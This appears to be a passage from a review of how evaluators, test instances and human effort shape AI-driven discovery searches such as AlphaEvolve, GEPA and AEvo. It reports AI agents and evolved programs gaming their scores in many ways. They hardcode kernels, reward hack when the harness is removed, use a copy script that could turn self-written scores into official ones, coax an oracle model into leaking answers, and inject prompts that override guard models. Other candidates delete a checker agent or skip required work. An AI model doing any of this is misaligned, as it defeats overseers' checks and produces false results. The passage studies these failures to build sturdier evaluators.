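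In robust-kbench, each task has several input configurations and starting states, which makes it harder for a kernel to succeed by hardcoding an answer. The benchmark measures running time in more than one way and collects data from profilers, tools that record what the hardware did. On the new tasks, the system's best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch, compared with the 50 times or more that Sakana had first reported for some operations.

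Other researchers still check Sakana's original kernels before using them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares a newer system with the archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If the kernel gamed the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

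### When the search can reach its own score

Some newer systems give a coding agent a whole workspace instead of asking a model for one edit at a time, which makes it harder to keep the evaluator separate. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEvo, a system with two agents. One agent produces candidates, and the other, the *meta-agent*, rewrites the first agent's goals, tools and notes. Both work inside a *harness*, a fixed set of programs that runs the evaluator and records the results. The agents can submit candidates, but the harness is supposed to keep them from reading the evaluator's code, opening hidden test files or writing official scores.

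The researchers tested the harness on a performance-engineering exercise published by Anthropic, where the goal is to make a program use as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. They ran AEvo without the harness, and also with the harness but without the meta-agent's written instructions.

| Setup | Runs listed | Runs with reward hacking | Best valid results, in cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
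| Full system | 1 | 0 | 1,138 |
| Without the written instructions | 3 | 0 | 1,407; 1,536; 2,379 |
| Without the harness | 3 | 2 | 1,167 |

Without the harness, two of the three runs turned to reward hacking and produced no valid result. The third came close to the full system's record.

Seven runs are too few to settle much. If the harness made no difference and the agent was going to cheat in two of the seven runs anyway, there would be a one-in-seven chance that both were in the group without a harness. Removing the harness also removed the organized records of earlier attempts, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of protecting the evaluator. Zhang and colleagues don't describe how the agent cheated in the two runs. Even so, the result is what one would expect if an agent under pressure to raise a number has access to the code that produces it.

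Files from AEvo's work on this exercise, printed in the paper's appendix, suggest that the protection was weaker than the main text claims. The sandbox kept the first agent from writing to the official score database, so the agent recorded its scores in a database in its own folder. The meta-agent later ran a script that copied them into the official database. As printed, the script copies each score without rerunning the program, so any false scores the agent had entered in its own database would have become official. The meta-agent probably wrote the script, since it is among the files that evolved during the run.

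Nothing in the paper suggests that the agent edited its scores, and anyone with the final program can recount its cycles. But apparently only written instructions kept the agent from changing its scores. The harness could have removed the risk by rerunning each program itself before recording a score.

### Models that give away the answer

Code can't measure everything people want from a candidate, so some evaluators include a language model. Georgiev and colleagues tried this in two artificial games, and in both the search learned to manipulate the model.

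In the first game, each candidate was a program that had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could evaluate the function at points it chose and ask questions of an "oracle", a language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. Scoring one candidate took a great many calls to the oracle, so the team used a very cheap model.

Early programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones phrased their questions so that the oracle stated the formula while explaining its answer. From then on, the search mostly made the programs better at tricking the oracle, and they no longer had to work out the function.

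The team fixed this by allowing the oracle to answer only "yes" or "no" and counting any other reply as "yes". A one-word reply can't contain a formula. However, the cheap model often gave wrong answers, especially about complicated functions. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, a program that asks 20 questions gets all the right answers only about 12% of the time.

The repair also doesn't fully prevent leaks, because it restricts only the form of the answers, not what the questions are about. A hypothetical program could still ask whether the first character of the formula comes before "m" in the alphabet, and go on to spell out the formula one answer at a time. With 64 possible characters, each one takes six questions, so a ten-character formula takes 60. Penalizing each question would discourage this.

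The second game was a logic puzzle in which the player questions guards who lie or tell the truth according to fixed rules. Language models played the guards, and the evolved program wrote the questions. The search found a prompt that overrode the guards' instructions. Once a guard stops following the rule that makes it lie, an ordinary question is enough. A person would instead solve the puzzle by finding a question that gives useful information even when a liar answers it.

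Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. The model receives both its instructions and the player's question as text, and nothing guarantees that it will give priority to the instructions. Limiting the guards to "yes" or "no" would not help, because the program needs only a truthful one-word answer. Prompt injection would not work on a conventional program playing the guards, but that program would need another way to understand questions in English.

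These games were artificial and used cheap models, so they don't show how often a stronger model would give in. But stronger models cost more, and a search may call the model hundreds of times for each candidate.

### Scoring whether a bijection is interesting

In *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (Brown, He and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians had a more practical reason to use a language model. They used OpenEvolve to look for *bijections*, rules that match each object in one set with exactly one object in another. Anyone can match two sets of the same size by listing both and pairing the objects in order, but mathematicians want a rule that works for sets of every size and explains why the sizes agree.

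Ordinary code computed one part of the score. It ran each candidate rule on every object in a small set and averaged three fractions: the share of the target set that the rule reached, the share of its outputs that were distinct, and the share of its outputs that belonged to the target set. A true bijection scores 1. For sets of 14 objects, a rule that reaches 13 targets and uses one of them twice scores (13/14 + 13/14 + 1)/3, or about 0.952.

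The matching-by-list trick also scores 1, and the models readily used it, so Brown and colleagues added a language model as a judge. It had to score cheating as zero, check whether the code did what its written description claimed, and reward simple rules that revealed a connection between the two sets. The final score was a weighted average of the judge's score and the score from the code.

The judge was very inconsistent. When the researchers had the same model score the same program repeatedly, the scores covered the whole possible range. Cheating programs still ranked too high when the researchers gave the judge too little weight, and programs with lucky scores misled the search when they gave it too much.

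An example with invented scores shows why no weight works well. Suppose a cheating program correctly gets 0 from the judge but 1 from the test code, while a legitimate but incomplete program gets 0.8 from both.

| Weight on the judge | Cheating program | Honest program | Gain from completing a 13-of-14 rule | Possible change from rerunning the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
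| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.038 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.024 | 0.50 |

The honest program outranks the cheating one only if the judge's weight is more than 20%. At that weight, random variation in a single judgment can change the score five times as much as going from a near miss to a true bijection does.

Averaging judgments would reduce the noise, but it could take many of them. If the judge's scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, an evaluator with a weight of 50% would need about 37 judgments of each candidate to make the typical error as small as the gain in the last row. Averaging also doesn't correct mistakes that the judge makes every time. In one problem, the researchers used a slightly unusual definition of a quantity called "bounce", and the judge's early feedback focused on redefining it. Because the system copies this feedback into the prompts for new candidates, the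 judge's misunderstandings can affect the search even if its scores have little weight.

Brown and colleagues suggest using language models to filter out cheating programs instead of scoring the good ones. Noise in the models' judgments then can't change the ranking of the programs that pass. Lange and colleagues similarly screen kernels in batches of eight, using three model-based checkers that look for different types of error. Only the four most promising kernels go on to a test on real hardware, which can still reject a bad kernel that the checkers passed. The checkers were right only 73% to 82% of the time during tuning, but in the main experiments they raised the share of valid kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%.

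A filter for cheating in bijections is not backed by such a test. If it misses one cheating program in twenty, a long search will probably produce one that gets through, and the perfect score from the code will then make that program a likely parent. The filter also has to catch kinds of cheating that nobody has described in advance. Brown and colleagues gave their judge examples of cheating and told the models not to list all the objects, which stopped that trick. In a later problem, the system wrote a program that searched through possible outputs until it found one with the required property. It scored almost perfectly, although a mathematician would have immediately rejected it as a search without any insight.

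The judge was least useful when the researchers asked for a *combinatorial interpretation*, a family of objects that a given formula counts. For example, 2ⁿ counts the ways to choose any number of items from n. Code could verify the number of objects, but the researchers couldn't get reliable judgments of whether an interpretation was interesting. They had trouble defining "interesting" in a prompt, and the programs were hard even for people to assess. Many came with long, promising descriptions that turned out to be ill-defined or nonsensical when someone tried to construct a single example.

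## Choosing the instances and workloads to test on

An evaluator can be accurate and hard to trick and still favor the wrong programs, because it scores them only on inputs that somebody chose. These inputs, called the *instance set*, are the problem sizes, data files or workloads on which the evaluator runs every candidate. A candidate's behavior on other inputs doesn't affect its score, so choosing the instance set is part of defining the objective.

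### Perfect squares only

Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the tiling problem with one uncovered cell in each row and column, shows this. The smallest number of tiles on an n × n grid is n + 2√n − 3, rounded up. For the olympiad's grid, with n = 2025, the minimum is 2,112 tiles, while the easy tiling uses 4,048.

Georgiev and colleagues wrote in the prompt that the program had to work for every n, but their evaluator ran it only on perfect squares. Of the numbers up to 2025, 45 are perfect squares, or about 2%. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares. When the team ran one of them on every n, it was also optimal for some other values of n, but its performance was inconsistent.

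The team doesn't describe what that program did between the squares, but it's easy to invent one that has the same weakness and would get full marks from the evaluator. Suppose it knows the best tiling for n = 36, which has 45 tiles. For n = 37 it adds one row and one column, leaves the new corner uncovered, and fills the rest with two long tiles. This uses 47 tiles, the optimum. If it keeps adding rows and columns this way, it uses 69 tiles at n = 48, where the optimum is 59. At n = 49 it switches to the best tiling for that size.

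The gap didn't affect the olympiad question, because 2025 is a perfect square (45²), but it would matter to anyone who took the program as a general solution. Georgiev and colleagues note that the best construction for all n differs slightly from the one for perfect squares, and they suggest testing on every n as a natural next experiment.

### Sizes, ranges and averages

The tiling evaluator tested a wide range of grid sizes, normalized each score and averaged the results. The team doesn't say how it normalized the scores, but the method can change the ranking. Using four extra tiles exceeds the optimum of 12 by a third on a 9 × 9 grid, but exceeds the optimum by only 0.2% on the 2025 × 2025 grid. Averaging the raw tile counts gives those four tiles the same weight on both grids, while first dividing each count by the grid's optimum gives them 176 times as much weight on the smaller one.

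An average can also hide a bad result on one instance. A program that is optimal on 99 grids but uses twice as many tiles as necessary on the hundredth is only 1% worse than optimal on average. A user who needs a rule for every n might prefer to score each program by its worst result.

The range of sizes matters just as much. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve also looked for small *Kakeya sets*, which are sets of points in a finite space that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, it found a set of p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for certain primes p. The team's score was the average normalized size over many large values of p. As a share of the space's p³ points, the second term is 6.7% when p = 13 but only 0.09% when p = 1,009. An evaluator that includes small primes therefore gives far more weight to improvements in the second term.

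Some heuristics also happen to work well for small primes. In one experiment, the team gave AlphaEvolve hints from a paper on Nikodym sets and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction. It succeeded after a few hundred iterations and improved on the construction slightly, but it used heuristics of this kind.

Testing a construction on a finite list of primes cannot show that it works for infinitely many. For promising Kakeya sets, the team asked Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, to derive and prove a formula for their size. They then compared the formula with the sizes they had computed for several primes. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so they had to check the proof by hand.

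### What the model may see

The user also decides which results to include in the prompts. In the tiling experiment, the evaluator scored large and small grids, but the prompts included pictures of AlphaEvolve's earlier tilings only for several small values of n. The team often prompted it to extrapolate the pattern in those pictures.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve generalizes better when it sees solutions only for small n. They base this on at least three problems, including the tiling problem. They think having less data encourages more fundamental ideas. A long list of solved cases may also make it easy to write a program that treats each case separately. Georgiev and colleagues give no figures comparing runs with more and fewer examples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

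They also found that scoring related problems together in one experiment significantly improved results, though again they give no measurements. In geometry, for example, they had the same search program arrange n points in d dimensions for different values of n and d. The advice applies even to users who want only one arrangement, since a method that works for one pair (n, d) is often a good starting point for another.

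### Renting computers that may disappear

In computer systems research, the instances are usually records of real workloads, called *traces*. Cheng, Liu and colleagues at UC Berkeley tested open-source search systems on about ten problems of this kind. They published two accounts in 2025, *Barbarians at the Gate* and the later, fuller *Let the Barbarians In*.

One of their problems is how to run a long computing job cheaply before a deadline. Cloud companies rent out spare machines, known as spot machines, at a discount of 60% to 90%, but can take them back at any time. Each move to a new machine also takes some setup time. At every step, a policy has to choose between a spot machine, a reliable full-price machine, and waiting.

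The baseline was Uniform Progress, the best published policy, from an award-winning 2024 paper. It is designed to keep a job on a steady schedule, so a job that needs 10 hours of computing within 20 hours should make half an hour of progress every hour. If the job falls behind, the policy must use any available machine, starting with spot machines. This can waste time, because if setup takes 12 minutes and the spot machine disappears after 15, the job gains only three minutes of work.

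The researchers supplied the following:

- **Simulator:** They reused the one from the 2024 paper.
- **Workloads:** They covered different regions, types of processor, setup delays, and shares of the available time that the job needed. For each combination, the search saw a sample of 30% of the traces.
- **Checks:** A candidate had to run, fit the simulator's interface, and meet every deadline.
- **Score and feedback:** The evaluator reported the average saving over Uniform Progress, statistics for each combination, and features of the traces, such as how often spot machines were available.
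- **Initial program:** They started from a simple greedy policy that used spot machines until it risked missing the deadline.

The best policy in the later paper cut average costs by 6% compared with Uniform Progress, and by up to 35% on a single trace. Finding it took about five hours and less than $30. The policy records when spot machines were available and estimates how long they tend to last. If the job has time to spare, it skips machines that look likely to disappear. As the deadline gets closer, it moves to a full-price machine and stays there until spot machines have been steadily available for a while.

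This result came from the best combination of search system and language model. The researchers ran each combination three times, with 100 iterations per run. Average costs were as follows, compared with 101.68 for Uniform Progress:

| Search system | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenEvolve | 112.7 | 107.4 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 107.2 | 105.0 |
| GEPA | 99.1 | 95.7 |

Only GEPA beat the published policy. In the earlier paper, OpenEvolve had beaten it by 7% in a 400-iteration run, so the limit of 100 iterations may have been too low for OpenEvolve.

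GEPA makes more use of individual instances than the other two systems. A candidate that does best on one trace can become a parent even if its average is poor. Cheng and colleagues credit this use of separate results for GEPA's success on four problems where the evaluator produces many such results. Their GPT-5 figures support this, since GEPA had the best average on all four, but with Gemini 3 it came first on only one and tied for first on another.

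The 6% may overstate how well the policy works on new traces. The researchers report final results on the "full evaluation set" and don't say whether this includes the 30% of traces used in the search. If it does, and the policy saved 10% on those traces, it saved about 4.3% on the rest.

They also tested how much detail about the results to show the model. Costs fell by 7.7% when they showed it only the total cost, by 13.0% with the five worst scenarios, and by 10.2% with a detailed breakdown for every trace. They conclude that too much detail leads to overfitting. This fits Georgiev's finding about examples, but the difference between 13.0% and 10.2% could be chance, because repeated runs of the same system in the main comparison often differed by several percent.

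### The Berkeley advice on evaluators

Cheng and colleagues recommend varied test sets that cover edge cases, a separate validation set, and a penalty on program length to discourage hard-coded answers. They say that testing on a single pattern of spot-machine availability made policies worse on unseen workloads. The appendix they cite for this instead compares using all of the training traces with using only 3% of them, and the results looked similar. Both findings could be true, since a small sample of many patterns may be more useful than a large sample of a single pattern.

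The instance sets in their other case studies were often small:

| Problem | What the evaluator ran |
| --- | --- |
| Scheduling jobs across several cloud regions | 106 traces |
| Copying data between clouds | 10 network configurations |
| Ordering database transactions | 5 workloads of 500 transactions |
| Reordering tables for language-model queries | 5 datasets |
| Controlling network congestion | 1 scenario, with slightly random timing |

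In the congestion scenario, ten senders start transmitting to one receiver at almost the same time, while an older transmission is already running. The best program cut the average queue by 49% with almost no loss of throughput. Its most effective change was to start each new transmission at a tenth of the maximum rate. The researchers call this counterintuitive, but ten senders at that rate exactly fill the link. Under the same rule, 100 senders would overload the receiver tenfold, and a single sender would start needlessly slowly. The match may be a coincidence, but the researchers describe no test with another number of senders.

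They also recommend combining several measures and adding *adversarial tests*, cases designed to expose cheating. In one problem, candidates had to spread the work of an AI model's many components, called experts, evenly over processors. One candidate balanced the work well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required every expert to have at least one copy.

In another case, the candidates were teams of AI agents that write software, and the evaluator counted failures of coordination and checking. One version improved its score by removing the agent that checked the work. That version's success rate on a separate programming benchmark was 30%, compared with 40% for the original program and 53% for an earlier version. The separate benchmark served as a *held-out check*, a test of the winning candidates on data or conditions not used in the search.

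Other exploits depended on how much of the code a candidate could change. When the researchers let candidates rewrite the whole file, one program deleted the variable that held the processors' memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running. Another cut data-transfer costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise starting with small edits to marked blocks of code and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

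### Random seeds and unfamiliar data

Choosing the best of many results can reward luck, even when nobody cheats. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, where they used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

Training a probe starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, so the same design gives a different probe for each seed. The researchers trained each design with 100 seeds, kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data, and reported its error on separate test data. Compared with using a typical seed, this reduced the test error by 0.008 on average, with a median of 0.003. Changing the design reduced the error more. With typical seeds, the best design had a test error of 0.025, compared with 0.064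 for a simple linear probe.

On the test data, the seed with the best validation score often did much worse than the best seed. One likely reason is that the test data was deliberately different. The validation data contained only short harmless prompts and short attacks, while the test data also included long prompts, conversations with several turns, and disguised attacks.

Three of the probes show how much this matters:

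| Test result | Attention probe | AlphaEvolve's probe | 20-head MultiMax probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short harmless prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.7% | 82.1% |
| Long attacks missed | 87.9% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

The three look similar on short prompts, but on long ones the attention probe misses most attacks and the MultiMax probe flags most harmless requests. The MultiMax probe adds up the highest scores from anywhere in the prompt, so a long prompt gives it far more chances of a false alarm than a short one. The long harmless prompts average more than 900,000 tokens (pieces of words).

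AlphaEvolve started from an attention probe and optimized a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks. This was an early version of the measure the researchers later used for testing, with somewhat different weights. AlphaEvolve's probe still had a lower overall test error than the attention probe, 2.53% against 3.53%. The researchers estimated that this would happen more than 96% of the time if they repeated the whole procedure of choosing the best of 100 seeds. AlphaEvolve's probe essentially tied with the best one they had designed by hand, which won 51% of the simulated comparisons.

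### Coverage and cost

One remedy for weak results on long prompts is to train on them. When Kramár and colleagues did this for one attention probe, its test error fell to 2.38%, but training required 22 times the resources. If an AlphaEvolve run had to train every candidate this way, a training budget for 1,000 candidates would cover only 45.

Wider coverage can also force people to accept worse measurements. Georgiev's function-guessing game used a cheap, unreliable oracle because the evaluator tried each program on about a hundred hidden functions, so that a program specialized in one type couldn't win by luck. The puzzle with lying guards had the same problem, since testing all 36 arrangements of guards and doors took 72 calls. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time but averaged only $83, because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood the questions.

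With a fixed budget, every additional instance means fewer candidates. Suppose a user can afford 100,000 simulations, which take about 28 hours at one second each. Suppose also that no candidate is really better than any other, but that each one's result on a single trace typically differs from its true average by 5%. The average over k traces is then typically off by 5%/√k, and the best of many candidates will look better than it is:

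| Candidates | Traces per candidate | Apparent gain of the best candidate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

All of these gains are due to luck. The last row is the most reliable, but its search of only 100 candidates is also the least likely to find a real improvement.

Cheng and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from quick, rough models to detailed simulators and finally the real system. The user could also add traces in stages, running 10,000 candidates on 10 traces each and then the best 100 on 1,000 new traces. This takes 200,000 simulations instead of the ten million needed to run every candidate on 1,000 traces. Because the second set of traces is new, a candidate's luck on the first 10 doesn't affect its second score. That luck still affects which candidates become parents if the system selects parents by their first scores.

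A quick first test can also reject good candidates when its results are noisy. GEPA requires a candidate to improve on a small batch before it runs the full test. In the congestion problem, where random start times changed the scores, GEPA rejected 89% to 97% of proposals, and Cheng and colleagues say some of these were valid. They suggest scoring each candidate several times and using the median, but five repetitions take as much computation as testing once on five times as many traces.

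## How much human work is done and how little is reported

People spend time on every part of a specification, including what a candidate represents, how the score treats near misses, which tolerances to allow and which inputs to test. Papers about automated discovery often report the size of the search and sometimes its price, but rarely how many hours someone spent on the evaluator or how many earlier versions of it failed. The most direct evidence comes from Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who followed mathematicians as they used AlphaEvolve on their own research problems.

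### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

The researchers spent nine months working with mathematicians and machine-learning researchers inside Google to turn AlphaEvolve from a command-line tool into a web interface. They then gave it to 11 outside mathematicians for three months. All were faculty or senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe. Some rarely wrote code, while others were proficient in Python. Each had a 45-minute introduction, with help on a first problem, and could then run whatever they liked.

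The evidence consists of interviews, messages in a channel that the participants shared with AlphaEvolve's developers, and logs of every experiment. The 11 mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, which is about 210 each, or 16 a week. They worked on far fewer problems than that, because they rarely ran just one experiment per problem. The usual sequence went like this:

1. The user describes the problem, often in a sentence or two, and an AI assistant drafts the problem statement, initial program and evaluator.
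2. The user tries the draft in a cheap local test, looks at the scores and pictures, and corrects it.
3. A short search run shows whether the score rises and what the leading candidates look like.
4. The user works out what went wrong, changes the specification and starts again.
5. When the short runs look sound, the user starts one that lasts several days.

A chart of one participant's runs on a matrix problem shows a string of short runs followed by multi-day ones. The researchers call this participant representative but don't publish charts for the other ten.

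### How users noticed cheating

A candidate program can be more than 1,000 lines long, so the mathematicians seldom judged a run by reading code. They looked at the score chart first. A flat line on the first day usually meant that something had broken. Later they checked whether the gains were big enough to be real, since a long series of tiny gains could come from rounding error or luck.

Apart from the chart, they relied most on the constructions themselves and on pictures of them. A picture can expose an exploit that isn't apparent from the score. For example, anyone looking at a drawing in Erdős's polygon problem would see that the corners had bunched together. Short AI-written summaries were vague, but they helped users decide which programs to examine more closely.

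Participants could doubt a good score even when they saw no sign of cheating. One couldn't tell whether a result was "just a lucky configuration or an interesting new strategy". Another let a run continue after it had found a good solution, to see whether it would find simpler ones. Users who knew which value would be interesting could tell when a run was leveling off short of it.

### Intentmaking

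Bäuerle and colleagues call this repeated revision *intentmaking*. They define it as discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with the AI system. Users alternate between intentmaking and *sensemaking*, which means interpreting what the system returns.

The term distinguishes this work from ordinary programming with an AI assistant, where someone who asks for a sorting function already knows what "sorted" means and only has to communicate it. The mathematician who wanted to slice every edge of a cube also had a clear goal, but had no reason to decide how much a near miss should count until the search stalled.

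The researchers compare the work to laboratory science, where people divide their time between studying nature and calibrating their instruments. A user who restarts because a candidate faked the length of a list is calibrating the instrument, while one who restarts after realizing that a general formula would be more useful than a single example has changed the goal. The study doesn't count the two kinds of restart separately, though separate counts would be useful because better software could remove many of the first kind and few of the second.

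### What the study didn't measure

Google DeepMind was studying its own product, and two of the study's authors, Novikov and Vũ, are also the first two authors of the AlphaEvolve paper. Eleven participants are enough to show that a pattern exists but too few to estimate how common it is among mathematicians, let alone engineers. The study had no comparison group working with a different tool or without one.

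The conditions were unusually generous. Participants had no strict limits on computing, so they may have restarted more often than someone paying for each run would. They could also ask AlphaEvolve's own developers for advice, which probably saved them time. More restarts would increase the amount of human work and the advice would reduce it, but the study does not show which effect was larger.

The biggest gap is that the study doesn't report hours worked, either per evaluator or in total. The number of experiments isn't enough to work them out. A typical participant would have spent about 17 hours over the three months if each experiment took five minutes of a person's attention, but about 105 hours if each took half an hour.

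The logs contain the evaluation function of every experiment, so the researchers could count how many times each mathematician changed the evaluator before starting a long run. Such a count would measure part of the human work, but they haven't published one.

### A few hours per problem

Georgiev and colleagues give the only general figure for human time, saying that setting up a problem for AlphaEvolve took "only up to a few hours" on average. At three hours each, their 67 problems would have taken about 200 hours, or five working weeks. They expect a traditional setup, without existing code or prior knowledge, would typically take significantly longer. Both statements are the team's impressions, reported without a time log.

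Their strongest example is the ring loading problem, which arises in the design of communication networks. An opponent writes down two lists of nonnegative numbers, u₁, ..., u_m and v₁, ..., v_m, with uᵢ + vᵢ at most 1 at every position. The player chooses either vᵢ or −uᵢ at each position, which makes a new list. Wherever this list is cut in two, the player wants the sum of the numbers before the cut to be as close as possible to the sum of those after it. No one knows the smallest limit on the difference between these sums that the player can guarantee, whatever the opponent writes.

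If a pair of lists forces a certain difference, the limit can't be lower than that difference. The mathematician Martin Skutella had found lists that force a difference of 1.1, and had proved that 19/14, or about 1.357, is always achievable. His computer had to check hundreds of millions of cases to find the lists, and he described the search as a "cumbersome undertaking for both the author and his computer". AlphaEvolve found lists of 15 numbers that force at least 1.119. Georgiev and colleagues say their effort was "measured in hours instead of weeks".

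This problem is about as easy to score as an open problem can be. With 15 positions, the player has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible choices, so the evaluator can try them all and report the best. That takes about half a million sums, which a computer finishes quickly. Because the evaluator doesn't rely on sample points, it can't miss a violation that falls between them. Ordinary rounding errors are far smaller than the improvement of 0.019.

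The team also didn't write the scoring code. A footnote thanks a colleague, Goran Žužić, for suggesting the problem and supplying the code. The paper doesn't say whether "hours" includes his time. If it doesn't, the example shows how little work remains once someone has provided an evaluator.

### The first problem and the sixty-seventh

A few hours is the time that people who already know the system well need to set up one more problem. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, experts inside Google "expended significant effort over many months" learning how to pose problems so that AlphaEvolve could solve them. That time includes learning how the system behaves. For kissing numbers, the experts had to discover that AlphaEvolve did better when it evolved a time-limited search than when it produced the points directly.

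If learning the system takes F hours and each further problem takes h, the average over n problems is

average hours = F/n + h.

Suppose F is 500 hours and h is 3 hours. Both numbers are invented, since nobody has published real ones. A newcomer with one problem then spends 503 hours, while a team with 67 problems averages about 10.5 hours per problem. Both would be telling the truth if the team reported that each setup took three hours and the newcomer reported three months.

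The nine months of design work shouldn't be used as an estimate of F, because the designers spent much of that time building an interface rather than writing evaluators. The developers also put what they had learned into the setup assistant's instructions, so some of that learning carries over to other people.

Georgiev and colleagues also report that they got better at prompting with practice. They found AlphaEvolve most effective on large groups of loosely related problems, where code is also easier to reuse. For example, their framework for the moving sofa problem also handled the version in which the sofa turns both ways, but the three-dimensional version needed a different representation.

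Diagnosing failed runs and checking results also take time, which "preparation time for the setup" may not include. Although setups were short, the team says that human time and page length, rather than computing power, limited the paper's scope.

### The same cycle in an AI company

Kramár and colleagues, who used AlphaEvolve to design classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, describe much the same cycle. They built an evaluator, did a small run, and looked at measures that the search wasn't optimizing. They worked out why those measures lagged behind the score, did a larger run, fixed the computing bottlenecks it exposed, and continued from there. The main run tested about 2,500 designs. They report "a large overhead in building and iterating on a successful environment", but don't quantify it.

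The evaluators had two recurring problems, reward hacking and noise. In one case of reward hacking, prompts meant to break a model's safety training crashed the server instead, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a success. As for noise, the researchers think that a large early improvement in their main run came partly from designs that happened to get favorable random starting values.

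The team simulated a simplified search to decide whether averaging over more random starts was worth the extra computation. Each program in the simulation had a random true improvement and a random measurement error. This work is also evaluator engineering, but the only trace it might leave in the final evaluator is a higher number of repetitions.

The prompt also caused some confusion late in the run, when the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers traced these comments to the prompt's wording, which asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of. Readers can follow this explanation only because the paper prints that wording.

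This account comes from the same company as AlphaEvolve, so it isn't fully independent. Still, the researchers were trying to build a classifier and had less reason to dwell on the user's experience. They also describe evaluator work together with the work of keeping a large computing job running, so even a total number of hours would have needed a breakdown.

### What discovery papers disclose

The papers differ widely in what they report about the human work behind a result. The table compares four of them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) is a fuller account of Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary language and uses a second component to check them.

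| Paper | Size of search | Money | Failures | Changes to the evaluator | Human time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Georgiev and colleagues | Model calls charted for a test problem | A few dollars, for that problem | Unsuccessful problems included | Several repairs described | Up to a few hours of setup per problem |
| Kramár and colleagues | About 2,500 candidates in the main run | Not given | Examples described | Some repairs described | "Large overhead" |
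| Feng and colleagues | Relative computing cost for some problems | Not given | All 700 Erdős problems accounted for | Checking prompt published for one test | Dates of the human review |
| Sander | 14 model calls | $27.72, itemized | Every failed attempt listed | Final checker described | Not given |

Georgiev and colleagues are unusually open about failure. They report every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. But readers can't tell from a list of failed problems how many runs failed on the successful ones. Similarly, their price of a few dollars covers only the model calls needed to beat an older bound on one simple inequality with the cheapest model, using an evaluator that already worked.

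The number of discarded specifications matters for the same reason as the number of candidates. If each version of an evaluator has a 5% chance of producing a false success that survives the final check, a researcher who tries 20 independent versions has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being misled at least once. A reader who sees only the last version can't correct for the earlier ones.

Feng and colleagues provide the clearest accounting of failed attempts. Besides the technically correct answers to the Erdős problems, they count 137 that were fundamentally flawed and 12 that were too ambiguous to classify. Aletheia ran from December 2 to 9, 2025, and mathematicians had essentially finished a quick first screening by December 21, 12 days after the run ended. Specialists then checked the surviving answers more carefully and sometimes consulted outside experts. These dates show that the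 review took some time, but not how many people worked on it or for how long.

They also published both of their attempts at FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. By majority expert opinion, one version of Aletheia solved four of them and the other solved five. Counting the better answer to each problem gives six. All three numbers are accurate, but reporting only the six would lead readers to overestimate what a single run achieves.

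OpenAI also attempted these problems. According to Feng and colleagues, who are competitors of OpenAI, experts regard five of its solutions as correct, but OpenAI acknowledged producing them with human guidance that it didn't disclose. If their account is right, comparing five with six is weak evidence of which system did more by itself.

### Ten records for $28

Sander's paper is the best test of what a published price covers because it itemizes the price carefully. Sander's Discovery Loop, which used a language model to rewrite a circle-packing program, ran for 14 rounds after the starting program. Eight rounds produced a new best program, five produced programs that the system rejected, and one produced no usable code. The rejected programs cost $11.41, or 41% of the total. The paper also names the processor and reports that the job ran for about eight hours overnight on a consumer PC.

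The listed charges add up to exactly $27.72, so the price covers only the model calls in the loop. It leaves out the work of writing the loop, the independent checker, and the code that downloads existing records and formats new ones for submission. It also leaves out the cost of an AI assistant that, according to the acknowledgments, helped with the infrastructure, the analysis and the manuscript.

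The most important omission is the starting program, which appears in the log at $0.00 even though it beat all ten records before the loop began. In the paper's totals for the 12 packings that Sander worked on, the old records add up to about 57.4, the starting program reached 59.39, and the final total was 59.98. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from a program with no recorded cost. It combined a standard optimization method with linear programming to choose the radii, and either Sander or an AI model had to know that this combination would work.

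Sander also mentions trying the system on mixed-integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers. In that experiment, 75% of the attempts to generate code failed. The paper gives no cost for the experiment.

This doesn't make the figure wrong, since the abstract clearly gives $27.72 as the cost of the language model. But the title presents $28 as the cost of ten records. One hour of work on the checker by someone who earns more than $28 an hour would have cost more than all the model calls. With a few days of work, the calls would have been a negligible part of the total.

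### Interaction cards and autonomy levels

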